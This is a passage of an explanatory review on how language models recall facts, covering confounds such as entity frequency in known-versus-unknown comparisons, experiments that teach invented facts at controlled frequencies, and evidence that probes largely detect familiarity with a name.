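# Testing factual recall mechanisms in language models with controlled knowledge injection

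## Why comparing known with unknown facts can mislead

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and it picks up facts during this training. For example, GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Given an obscure person's name followed by "was born in", such a model will usually still produce a city, though often the wrong one.

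A reliable internal sign that a model lacks a fact would let developers catch a wrong answer before anyone reads it. The obvious way to look for one is to compare the model's internal activity on facts it gets right with its activity on facts it gets wrong. But the two sets differ in much more than whether the model has the fact. Most importantly, the names in the first set have usually appeared far more often in training, so a difference in activity may reflect how common a name is and have little to do with recall. To avoid this problem, experimenters have taught models invented facts at set frequencies or compared two facts about the same person or thing.

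### The standard account of recall

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The prompt supplies s and r, and the model has to produce o, which many researchers call the attribute.

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT-2 XL, and their values along the way are the model's activations. Each layer adds the outputs of two components to the vector at each token. Attention brings in information from that token and the ones before it, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at that token alone. The model predicts the next word from the final vector at the last token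 of the prompt, called the answer position. Information flows only forwards through the text, so the last token of a name is the first place where the whole name is available. The activations at the name's tokens are called the subject representation.

To find out which activations matter, Meng and colleagues ran the model three times on the same prompt. In the clean run it answers normally. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, and the model usually loses the answer. In the third run they corrupt the name again but copy a single activation back in from the clean run. The effect of that activation is

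P(correct answer, corrupted run with one activation restored) − P(correct answer, corrupted run).

This is an example of activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the contribution of MLPs peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers receive an encoding of the subject and output memorised properties of it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

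Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, divided factual recall into three steps. In the first, the early layers add information about the subject to its representation. To measure this, they translated the activation at the last subject token into its 50 highest-scoring vocabulary tokens and counted how many occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. Switching off the early MLPs cut it by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention.

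In the second step, information about the relation reaches the answer position. In the third, called extraction, attention draws the requested attribute out of the enriched subject representation. Experiments that blocked attention between chosen positions support this order. When the answer position could not attend to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. In 68.2% of the queries, at least one attention update at the answer position already had the model's final answer as its top token. That token had ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject representation, so extraction involves selecting among many stored attributes.

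Later work has cast doubt on the idea that a fact is stored in one place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing results explain only a further 0.1% of the variance in whether an edit succeeds once the edited layer is known. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found a second workable set of layers for about 80% of the facts they tested in two newer models. Most researchers still use the broad framework of enrichment followed by extraction.

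Geva and colleagues studied only queries that the model answered correctly, so their account describes successful recall but leaves open where the process breaks down when the model lacks a fact. The subject representation might never acquire the attribute, or it might acquire the attribute but extraction might fail. Distinguishing these possibilities requires comparing known facts with unknown ones, and that comparison can mislead.

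### What else differs between the two groups

Whether a fact counts as known depends on the test. Geva and colleagues count a fact as known if the model's most likely next token begins the correct answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) treats knowledge as accessible if the model correctly answers at least one of several equivalent wordings of a question, so some facts that fail the first test would pass the second.

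After sorting facts into known and unknown, the experimenter can most simply compare the two groups by an average, such as the mean norm (length) of the activation vector. A more sensitive method is to use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property such as "known" from the activations. Researchers often score probes and other detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5. A probe will use anything in the activations that correlates with the label, whether or not it is related to recall.

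An invented example shows how much entity frequency can distort the comparison. Suppose a model knows 800 of 1,000 facts about frequent entities and 100 of 1,000 facts about rare ones. The activation norm is 10.0 for every frequent entity and 9.5 for every rare one, whether or not the model knows the fact.

| | Known facts | Unknown facts | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent entities | 800 | 200 | 10.0 |
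| Rare entities | 100 | 900 | 9.5 |
| Average norm | 9.94 | 9.59 | |

The norm averages (800 × 10.0 + 100 × 9.5) / 900 = 9.94 for known facts and (200 × 10.0 + 900 × 9.5) / 1,100 = 9.59 for unknown ones. The rule "call it known if the norm exceeds 9.75" classifies 1,700 of the 2,000 facts correctly, and the norm reaches an AUROC of 0.85 as a detector of knowledge. But its AUROC is 0.5 within either the frequent or the rare entities, so it is detecting rarity rather than knowledge. Gaps of this size occur in real models. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured norms about 5% smaller for one class of wrong answers, which fell mostly on less popular subjects.

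Activation patching has the same problem. Unlike a probe, it can show that an activation affects the answer. But if an experimenter copies the subject representation of a famous person into a run about an obscure one, the copied vector carries over every difference between the two names, including how often each appeared in the training data.

The comparison is also confounded by how often the particular fact appeared in the training data, not just how often the entity did. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained twelve models of up to a billion parameters on Wikipedia text in which they had labelled the mentions of each entity. They counted the passages in which a question's subject and its answer occur together. This count tracked the models' accuracy better than either the number of passages about the subject or the subject's page views, the usual proxy for popularity.

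The same ranking appears inside models. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured how well a single linear map per relation approximates the model's computation of the object from the subject. The map's quality correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and objects appear together, at 0.66 with subject frequency and at 0.59 with object frequency. Matching known and unknown facts only on the popularity of their subjects therefore leaves co-occurrence, the better predictor, uncontrolled.

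Rare names also tend to split into more tokens than common ones. GPT-2 breaks "Pietro Mennea" into four (Piet, ro, Men, nea), while a common name may need only one or two. The early layers have to combine these tokens before the model can link an attribute to the full name, so a difference between known and unknown facts at the name's last token could come from this extra processing. Hochman and colleagues control for this in their patching experiments by pairing each name with a substitute of the same type and token count.

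Differences between relations can also confound the comparison. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models questions about made-up subjects, 200 for each of 15 relations. No answer could be right, so the models should always have declined. How often they answered anyway varied by relation, and correlated at 0.58 to 0.84 with how closely a linear map fits that relation. For real subjects, relations with a better linear fit also had a higher share of correct answers when the model did answer. The relation is therefore associated with both the model's internal computation and whether a fact is classed as known. If the known facts are mostly about countries and the unknown facts mostly about company directors, a probe can separate the two groups by detecting the relation. Lu and colleagues stress that their result is correlational,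 and that they could not observe how frequent each relation was in the models' training data.

A model can also answer correctly without recalling the fact, by guessing or by relying on a superficial cue. For example, someone with a Korean-sounding name is more likely than most to be a citizen of South Korea, so a model can get the citizenship right without having stored anything about the person. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, inspected the 1,209 items that GPT-2 XL completes correctly in CounterFact, the dataset behind much of the recall account. They judged that 510 probably rest on such cues and that the model was unlikely to have memorised 365, because their subjects are too obscure. When they repeated the tracing on cleaner subsets, exact recall again pointed to the mid-layer MLPs, while guesses and name-based shortcuts depended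 more on late MLPs at the answer position. Results from a "known" group that mixes these cases therefore combine different internal patterns.

The last confound is confidence. Predictions are mostly confident for known facts and hesitant for unknown ones, so activations near the answer position could differ because the model is close to settling on one word, regardless of where that word came from. Predictions can be confident even when there is no fact to recall. Saynova and colleagues call a prediction confident if it ranks among the top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt, and by this standard they collected 8,352 confident predictions from GPT-2 XL about people who do not exist.

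### Equal exposure in three senses

The natural remedy is to hold exposure fixed, but exposure can mean at least three things. Suppose a cellist called Edda Varnholt is named in 200 training sentences. Of these, 150 mention the cello, and three say she comes from Trieste, always in the phrase "the Trieste-born Varnholt".

Varnholt's entity exposure is 200, the number of times she appears in any statement. Fact exposure is the number of times a particular fact is stated, which is 150 for her instrument and three for her birthplace. Form exposure covers the wordings and question formats on which the model has trained. It has seen her birthplace in only one wording and has not trained on the question "Where was Varnholt born?" If the model names her instrument but misses her birthplace, comparing the two facts holds entity exposure constant because both are about her, but fact exposure still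 differs, with 150 statements for one and three for the other.

In real text, the number of times a fact's subject and answer are mentioned together is an imperfect measure of how much evidence the model had for that fact. A sentence may use "she" or "the soloist" instead of the name. Among facts whose subject and answer were mentioned together more than 1,000 times, Gottesman and colleagues found that explicit names were more common for the facts the model got right. Two names can also share a passage that does not state the fact in question, as "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often do in text unrelated to his birth. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) also points out that models seldom learn a fact in isolation, because other sentences may hold enough information for an educated guess.

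### Finding unknown facts at equal exposure

Suppose that an experimenter could count perfectly. A harder problem remains, and it is one of logic. Let K be 1 if the model knows a fact and 0 if not, let E be the exposure, and let A be some internal measurement such as the norm. The quantity of interest is the difference at a fixed level of exposure e:

average of A when K = 1 and E = e, minus average of A when K = 0 and E = e.

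If exposure fully determined knowledge, one of these averages would be missing at every exposure level. With a threshold of 50 statements, for example, the model would know every fact stated 60 times and no fact stated 40 times. Statisticians use the term overlap for the requirement that both groups occur at the same level. Where overlap fails, more data cannot create it, and a regression that controls for exposure would only extrapolate each group's results to levels where that group has no facts.

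In real models, how often a fact appears in training doesn't fully determine whether the model recalls it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that frequency strongly predicts recall, and that this link appears early in training and then strengthens. But between checkpoints of their billion-parameter model, Gottesman and colleagues found that it gained 8% of the facts whose subject and answer had appeared together at most ten times, and lost 5.2% of those with more than 1,000 such appearances. They counted a fact as learned if the model answered at least one question linking subject and answer. Experimenters can therefore find unknown facts at high exposure and known ones at low exposure, though probably not many of either.

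If two facts appear equally often in a model's training data but the model recalls only one, some other difference between them must be responsible, and that difference may also affect the activations.

A known fact and an unknown one may differ in how closely the test question resembles the training sentences. They may also differ in when they appeared in training, since there is more time for facts that appeared early to be forgotten. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, the timing of a fact's appearance did make a difference, and the pattern varied by relation. Merullo and colleagues, however, found that the linear structure of a relation depends on its accumulated frequency whatever the stage of training, so timing may matter for single facts and much less for the relation as a whole.

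The random seed introduces chance by setting the network's initial weights and often the order of its training data. One could therefore make an unusually clean comparison by training the same model twice, with different initial weights but the same data in the same order, and finding a fact that one copy has learned and the other has not. The name, the relation, the answer and all three kinds of exposure would then be identical. However, separately initialised networks do not share a coordinate system, so one can compare their norms or detector scores but cannot simply subtract one activation from the other.

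A model can also fail to store a fact because it has a limited number of parameters. Which facts it fails to store may depend on what else it had to learn at the time. Gottesman and colleagues found that larger models did better on frequent facts but hardly better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than 100 times. Larger size alone therefore does not solve the problem for rare facts, at least up to a billion parameters.

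A model can also fail to recall a fact that appeared in its training data often enough to be learned, because a competing association is stronger. Cheang and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", because Obama and Chicago often appear together. Such a fact counts as unknown, but the model may have a rich representation of the subject and answer confidently, so the case may differ greatly from a fact about an unfamiliar person.

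In existing text, several of these causes usually occur together and can't be controlled, but an experimenter who makes up the facts can choose which of them to vary.

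## How invented facts are taught at set frequencies

If a researcher makes up a fact, the only statements of it in a model's training data should be the ones the researcher added, which can be counted. Pretraining is a model's initial training on a large body of text, and fine-tuning is a shorter round on a small, specialised set of examples. The four main designs are to pretrain a model from scratch on text about invented people, insert invented passages into an otherwise ordinary pretraining job, continue pretraining a finished model on new text, and fine-tune a finished model.

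| Design | What the experimenter fixes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch on invented biographies | Every mention of every person, fact and wording | Whether small models trained on narrow text resemble large ones |
| Injection into a pretraining job | Number, wording and timing of the inserted texts | Whether the ordinary text also contains the names or hints at the answers |
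| Continued pretraining of a finished model | Number, wording and order of the new texts | What the model met earlier, unless its training data are public |
| Fine-tuning | Number of passes over each statement or question | What the model met earlier, and how much of any gain comes from learning the question format |

Pretraining from scratch gives the most complete record of what the model has seen, but few researchers can afford it for a large model. Fine-tuning is cheap, but the model learns the format of the questions along with the facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) separates these two kinds of learning by training on a mixture of real facts the model already knows and facts it does not. Accuracy on the known facts reflects how well the model adapted to the format, while accuracy on the unknown ones reflects new learning. A third set, of known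 facts left out of training, shows whether fine-tuning damages what the model already knew.

### Building a biography corpus

Most experiments that train from scratch use a format that Allen-Zhu and Li introduced in 2023. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, describe a version built for tracking knowledge throughout training. They give each invented person a unique full name, drawing first and middle names from a list of 900 and last names from a list of 1,000, which allows 810 million combinations. Each person also gets a randomly drawn birthplace, current location, university, degree subject, employer and birth date. The values are realistic; birthplaces, for instance, come from a list of the world's 800 largest cities.

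Zucchet and colleagues turn these records into text using 25 sentence templates for each attribute, such as one saying that a person is a native of some city. For each person, they set aside five templates for testing and use the other 20 in training. The split differs between people, so the model learns every template but never trains on the test sentences about a given person. It therefore can't predict correctly by repeating a memorised sentence. Each time a person comes up in training, the program picks new templates and shuffles the six sentences, because varied wording helps the model learn facts it can use elsewhere.

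In every template, the name and the type of attribute come before the value. The model has read whose birthplace the sentence is about before it has to predict "Shanghai", so predicting it tests recall. Zucchet and colleagues can run this test at any point in training without first teaching the model to answer questions. They count an attribute as correct only if the model predicts all of its tokens.

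The format does not separate entity exposure from fact exposure. Each biography repeats the person's name in six sentences and states each attribute once. A person who appears in 50 biographies therefore has an entity exposure of 300 and a fact exposure of 50 for every attribute, so the two always rise together. To separate them, researchers must leave out some facts about a person or state facts at different rates.

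### The no-knowledge baseline

A model can do fairly well on a biography corpus without knowing anything about any individual. It may have learned which cities occur as birthplaces and spread its predictions accordingly. Researchers therefore need to know how low the loss can go with this general knowledge alone.

The loss on a single value is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose value v occurs with frequency p(v) and the model, whatever the name, predicts it with probability q(v). With logarithms to base 2, the average loss in bits is

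−Σ p(v) log₂ q(v) = H(p) + D(p, q).

H(p) is the entropy of the values, −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v). D(p, q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictions are from the true frequencies. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the lowest loss a model can reach without individual knowledge is the entropy, which Zucchet and colleagues call the no-knowledge baseline.

The entropy of n equally likely values is log₂ n. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) uses a corpus of 10,000 people whose birth cities are drawn uniformly from 200 invented ones, so the baseline is log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. If a model could use the name to rule out half the cities, its loss would fall by one bit. This baseline is accurate when the cities come up almost equally often, as they do with 10,000 people. With only 400 people, some cities would by chance be noticeably more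 common, and the baseline would drop to about 7.2 bits. In small experiments, it is therefore safer to compute the entropy from the values actually drawn.

A loss below the baseline on held-out sentences shows that the model has learned something about individuals, but the average loss doesn't show how that knowledge is distributed. The average is 5.7 bits both for a model that predicts the birthplace perfectly for a quarter of the people and has learned nothing about the rest, and for one that narrows every person's birthplace down to 53 equally likely cities. Sorting facts into known and unknown therefore requires a score for each fact.

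The number of possible values also affects that sorting. The same corpus includes eight blood types, so a model that guesses is right one time in eight, compared with one in 200 for birth cities. If a single correct answer counts as knowledge, the "known" group will contain many lucky guesses about blood type. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) makes guessing much harder by giving each of 400 invented people a salary drawn from all whole-dollar amounts between $25,000 and $425,000. Almost all the salaries differ, so the baseline for salary is about log₂ 400, or 8.6 bits. Even a model that had learned the full list of salaries would guess right only about once in 400 tries, and predicting a common round number would not help.

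In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, mostly on a model with 44 million parameters, the loss quickly fell to the no-knowledge baseline and stayed there before falling further. This plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. During it, the model could recall almost none of the facts despite having processed the names repeatedly, so repeated exposure does not guarantee recall even in a very simple corpus. For people absent from training, the loss later rose above the baseline because the model had begun to make confident but wrong predictions about them.

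### Injecting facts during pretraining

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) carried out an early and detailed dose study partway through pretraining. They used OLMo, whose developers publish its training data and intermediate checkpoints. They resumed training the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters from checkpoints taken after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They also restored the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, so that training continued much as before.

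GPT-4 wrote 120 passages about fictional entities, such as a government of Mars. Chang and colleagues inserted 40 into the training data once, another 40 ten times in identical words, and the last 40 ten times with new wording each time. The repeats came 100 training steps apart, each step being one parameter update on a batch of about 4 million tokens. After 1,000 steps, they trained the model for another 1,500 on ordinary text alone to measure forgetting.

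Each passage had 15 test sentences with the ending missing. Five came straight from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five required combining several statements. The score was the log probability the model assigned to the missing ending. The gain from an exposure was the highest score in the 50 training steps after it minus the score just before it. The window is needed because the optimiser spreads the effect of each batch over several updates.

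Each exposure produced an immediate rise, then a decline. The rise was largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for sentences that combined statements. Chang and colleagues plot these gains instead of listing them, but the comparisons between conditions are clear. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the smaller one, while later checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones. The first exposure had the largest effect, and later ones had roughly equal effects.

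To measure forgetting, they calculated the share of the total gain that remained t steps after the last peak:

retained share = (score at t − score before the first exposure) / (score at the last peak − score before the first exposure).

This share fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of t, the number of elapsed steps. For the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, each tenfold increase in t removed 25 percentage points of the gain on copied sentences after identical repeats and 21 points after reworded ones. Identical repeats gave larger gains at first, but those gains faded faster, so the two schedules reached a similar level by step 2,000.

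Chang and colleagues conclude that duplicated text tends to be forgotten faster. Their figures support this less firmly for the smaller model, whose slope at the same stage of training was 0.24 after identical repeats and 0.26 after reworded ones.

Chang and colleagues also extended the fitted lines to the point where none of the gain would remain. For copied sentences after identical repeats, the larger model at 500 billion tokens would lose the whole gain after about 100 billion more tokens. If a fact's appearances were further apart than a threshold like this, the model would lose each gain before the next one and never learn the fact. This would explain why models are poor at rare facts, but the 100 billion figure is an extrapolation to about 25,000 steps from only 1,500 observed after the injections ended.

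The study is also limited as a measure of dose because it compares only one exposure with ten and scores probabilities without checking whether the model would produce the answer. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested many more doses over whole pretraining runs. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. For comparison, they trained matching models on the same corpus without the insertions. With 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus picked the right personal detail from a list nearly every time when the prompt included the rest of the biography. Accuracy fell considerably when the prompt gave only the name. Whether a fact counts as known at a given dose can therefore depend on the prompt.

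In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) reduced the cost of such work by running ten experiments in one pretraining run. The experiments together changed 1.8% of the training tokens. Facts injected for one experiment might affect another, so they developed a test for such interactions using short continued-pretraining runs, and found the interactions negligible. In the experiment on invented facts, an algorithm measured the probability the model assigned to the facts every 1,000 steps and adjusted how often they appeared to keep that probability near a target. By the end of training, the model correctly answered 25% of the questions about these facts.

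### Are the names new and the answers unguessable?

An invented name may not be new to the model. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Wang and Song asked three commercial models whether they recognised each name in a set as that of a specific real person, and instructed them not to guess. Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed to recognise 19.9% of the synthetic control names, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 5.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

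Some of these claims may be true. Wang and Song excluded a control name if a person with that name had an entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and the entry had at least ten links to Wikipedia and its sister sites. A less prominent person could still share the name and appear in the training data. Other claims are probably false, prompted by a name that only sounds familiar. Either possibility is a problem for an experiment that assumes zero exposure before injection. If the model is commercial, nobody outside the company can search the training data to find out which applies.

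Researchers with an open corpus can search it for matches to their inserted texts, as Wei and colleagues did before removing 7,540 matching documents. But even a full name that appears nowhere else usually consists of common parts. Zucchet and colleagues combined some of the most used names in the world, so only the combinations would be new to an already pretrained model. The best comparison is with names that the experimenter makes in the same way but never injects. When a 32-billion-parameter model in *The Cost of Compression* (2026) chose among ten answers about entities it had never been taught, its error rate stayed close to the 90% expected from guessing.

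In *SYNTHWORLDS*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) produced two sets of documents from the same 161,000 connected Wikidata facts, one about real entities and one about invented ones. The sentence structure is the same in both sets, but Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Dates change too, since a real date could give an entity away. Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage gap as performance on the real version minus that on the invented one.

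The relations and sentences match, so neither can explain a difference between the two versions. But renaming removes both the model's stored facts and its familiarity with the name. To separate these effects using the parallel documents, a researcher would also have to train a model on the invented version and vary how often each name and each fact appears.

A model may be able to infer the answer from a person's name even when the name is new. Wei and colleagues chose names to suit each person's nationality. This makes the biographies more plausible but lets a model infer the nationality from the name, the shortcut that Saynova and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL. A model can also infer one attribute from another. Allen-Zhu and Li's original biographies linked a person's location to their employer, and Zucchet and colleagues removed that link. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) likewise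 uses invented people whose answers are unrelated to their names.

Passages written by a language model are harder to check. In one of Chang and colleagues' test sentences, the model must name the moon of Mars that signed an agreement with the planet, and the answer is Deimos. Mars has only two moons, so a model could do well without training on the passage. Measuring the change from the score before injection removes this advantage from the average gain, but it doesn't help a researcher tell whether the model can recall the fact.

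A model may also improve because it has learned the style and subject matter of the invented texts. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset of realistic documents about fictional events, reports signs that this explains part of the gain in its experiments. Testing the model on questions about fictional documents left out of training would show how large that part is.

### When equal counts have unequal effects

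An experiment can show how repetition affects recall only if the number of times each fact appears is chosen without regard to how easy the fact is to learn. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text a number of copies, so any difference in average recall between 4 and 64 copies, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the number of copies. The texts with zero copies show how well the model does without exposure. Chang and colleagues instead used passages 1 to 40 on their list for the reworded schedule, 41 to 80 for the identical repeats and 81 to 120 for the single exposure, and do not mention shuffling the list. If the order had any pattern, easier passages could have ended up in one schedule.

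Algorithms that adjust how often a fact appears according to how well the model has learned it create a more serious problem, because a high count may reflect the fact's difficulty. Bordt and Pawelczyk's method shows how much exposure it takes to reach a target, but it can give harder facts more exposure. *When to Review* (2026) can do the same, because it schedules each text's next appearance according to how well the model has retained it.

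Random sampling also makes the number of appearances vary from person to person. Zucchet and colleagues pick a person at random for each new biography. If the average person appears 50 times, the standard deviation is about seven, so some will appear fewer than 40 times and others more than 60. Researchers who want to compare facts at equal exposure should therefore record how many times each person actually appears.

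The same number of exposures can have very different effects depending on when in training they occur. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them. When they inserted the same texts only in the last quarter, the model retained more than when they spread them over the whole run. Chang and colleagues' slope of 0.25 implies that, if two facts had the same number of exposures and the same initial gain, one last seen 10 steps ago would retain 50 percentage points more of that gain than one last seen 1,000 steps ago.

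Order also affects recall when a model learns facts one after another. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model 20 invented facts in sequence. After the last one, the model correctly answered only 2.9% of questions about the first 19 if training had repeated a single statement of each fact, compared with 36.8% if training had used varied examples.

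The effect of a given number of repetitions also depends on other training conditions. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies left a weaker trace in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. In *The Cost of Compression*, errors increased with the number of injected facts, and they increased earlier for reworded questions than for direct ones. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) studied training with 4-bit numbers, which saves computing power, on synthetic facts seen between 1 and 256 times. By the end of training, the low precision had reduced recall by 11 to 12 percentage points for facts seen two to four times, but by no more than one point for facts seen 32 times or more.

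Corpus size and precision are the same for every fact within a single run, so they affect comparisons between models more than comparisons between facts. Timing and attribute type can differ from fact to fact. Wei and colleagues found that their models learned occupations, email addresses and identification codes to different degrees, although each biography stated all three and they therefore appeared equally often. Randomly assigning exposure cannot remove these differences among facts shown equally often, because the experimenter does not control which facts the model learns during training.

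## The view that the differences mark familiarity with the entity

Entity familiarity is an internal signal that a name appeared in a model's training data, regardless of which facts the model learned about the entity. If this signal accounts for most of the internal difference between known and unknown facts, the difference should shrink in comparisons of right and wrong answers about equally familiar people. It should also remain when a model recognises a name but gets the facts wrong. Studies of real entities support both predictions, although none controlled how often each name appeared in the training data.

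### Known-entity and unknown-entity directions

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave the view its present form in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest.

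They then examined the activation at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Most weights are zero for any given input, so one can count how often each direction is active. The score of a direction was

share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active,

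with the sign reversed in the search for directions that mark unknown entities. To find directions that work for every type of entity, Ferrando and colleagues took each direction's lowest score across the four types and chose the direction for which this was highest.

The best directions lay in the middle layers. The known-entity direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity direction on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Most people would guess who Michael Joordan is, so a reaction to the misspelling looks more like a check on the name than a search for facts. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity direction was active more often on these titles and the known-entity direction less often, as expected if the two track exposure.

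The directions also influence the model's answers. When Ferrando and colleagues steered the smaller chat model by adding the unknown-entity direction to its activations, it refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the known-entity direction made it invent details about a basketball player who does not exist. The parts of the attention mechanism that extract attributes normally attend more to known names, but adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to known names. A familiarity signal may therefore help determine whether the model extracts attributes.

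Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default the model declines to answer, and features for known entities switch the refusal off. One example is the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the fact in question.

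The architecture gives another reason to expect a signal about the whole entity. The activations at a name depend only on the name and the words before it, so they are identical in "Edda Varnholt plays the" and "Edda Varnholt was born in". They therefore cannot show which of the two facts the model will fail to recall.

However, Ferrando and colleagues' labels cannot separate familiarity from knowledge, because the entities the model knows more about usually also appeared more often in training. Ferrando and colleagues found a different direction, at a token just before the answer, that separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. This direction was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information. This suggests that a model has some signal of uncertainty about the answer besides its recognition of the name, though the correct and wrong answers again concerned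 different entities.

### Errors about familiar people

Cheang and colleagues went further by dividing wrong answers into two kinds. They put 12,293 queries built from Wikidata to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For every wrong answer, they ran the query again with attention from the answer position to the person's name blocked, and measured how far the model's predictions moved. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original distribution P and the new distribution Q,

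½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M), with M = ½ (P + Q),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if blocking the name changes nothing.

They called an error associated if the shift was larger than the average shift for correct answers, since the answer then depended heavily on the name. An example is saying that Obama was born in Chicago. They called the remaining errors unassociated, such as guessing "Portland" for the unfamiliar name Brenda Johnston. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, and Mistral's totals were similar.

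By most internal measures, associated errors resemble correct answers. The norm of the subject representation was nearly the same for both, but about 5% lower for unassociated errors in LLaMA's middle layers. At layer 25, the average cosine similarity between activations at the answer position (1 for vectors that point the same way) was about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but 0.5 among unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues explain that when little information arrives from the name, the activations mainly reflect the prompts' shared wording and so remain similar.

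They attribute the difference in norm to exposure. An MLP produces a smaller output when its input aligns poorly with the directions its weights respond to most strongly, and the names involved in unassociated errors were less well aligned. They believe the model had learned these names less thoroughly during pretraining.

LLaMA's results by popularity fit this explanation. Cheang and colleagues divided people into three bins by their monthly Wikipedia page views. In the lowest bin, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the highest bin, 52% were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors.

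These shares also show why comparing associated errors with correct answers nearly holds entity exposure constant. When unassociated errors are excluded, the error rate barely varies with popularity. It is 14/(14 + 52), or 21%, in the highest bin and 1/(1 + 5), or 17%, in the lowest. When associated errors are excluded instead, the error rate is 40% in the highest bin and 95% in the lowest.

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several detectors could tell each kind of error from correct answers. They trained the probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested them on 200 of each. The AUROCs for LLaMA were as follows.

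| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject representation | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the final activation at the answer position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do, without any access to the model. For associated errors, page views are useless and the probes also lose most of their power. This is the best evidence that much of what probes detect is familiarity.

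Training the model to refuse produced the same pattern. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse on unassociated errors and keep its correct answers. It then refused 82% of new unassociated cases but only 28% of associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% of correct answers it wrongly refused.

Even so, the probes stayed above chance on associated errors. The 95% confidence interval is 0.63 to 0.67 for the subject probe and 0.66 to 0.72 for the answer-position probe. The activations therefore contain some information that separates a few associated errors from correct answers when page views cannot. That information may reflect whether the model has the right fact, but there are simpler explanations. In the prompts, the relation comes before the name, as in "The name of the father of", so even the subject representation can reflect which relation the question is about. If the model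 confuses mothers more often than birth dates, that alone could slightly raise a probe's score.

### Problems with the labels and with page views

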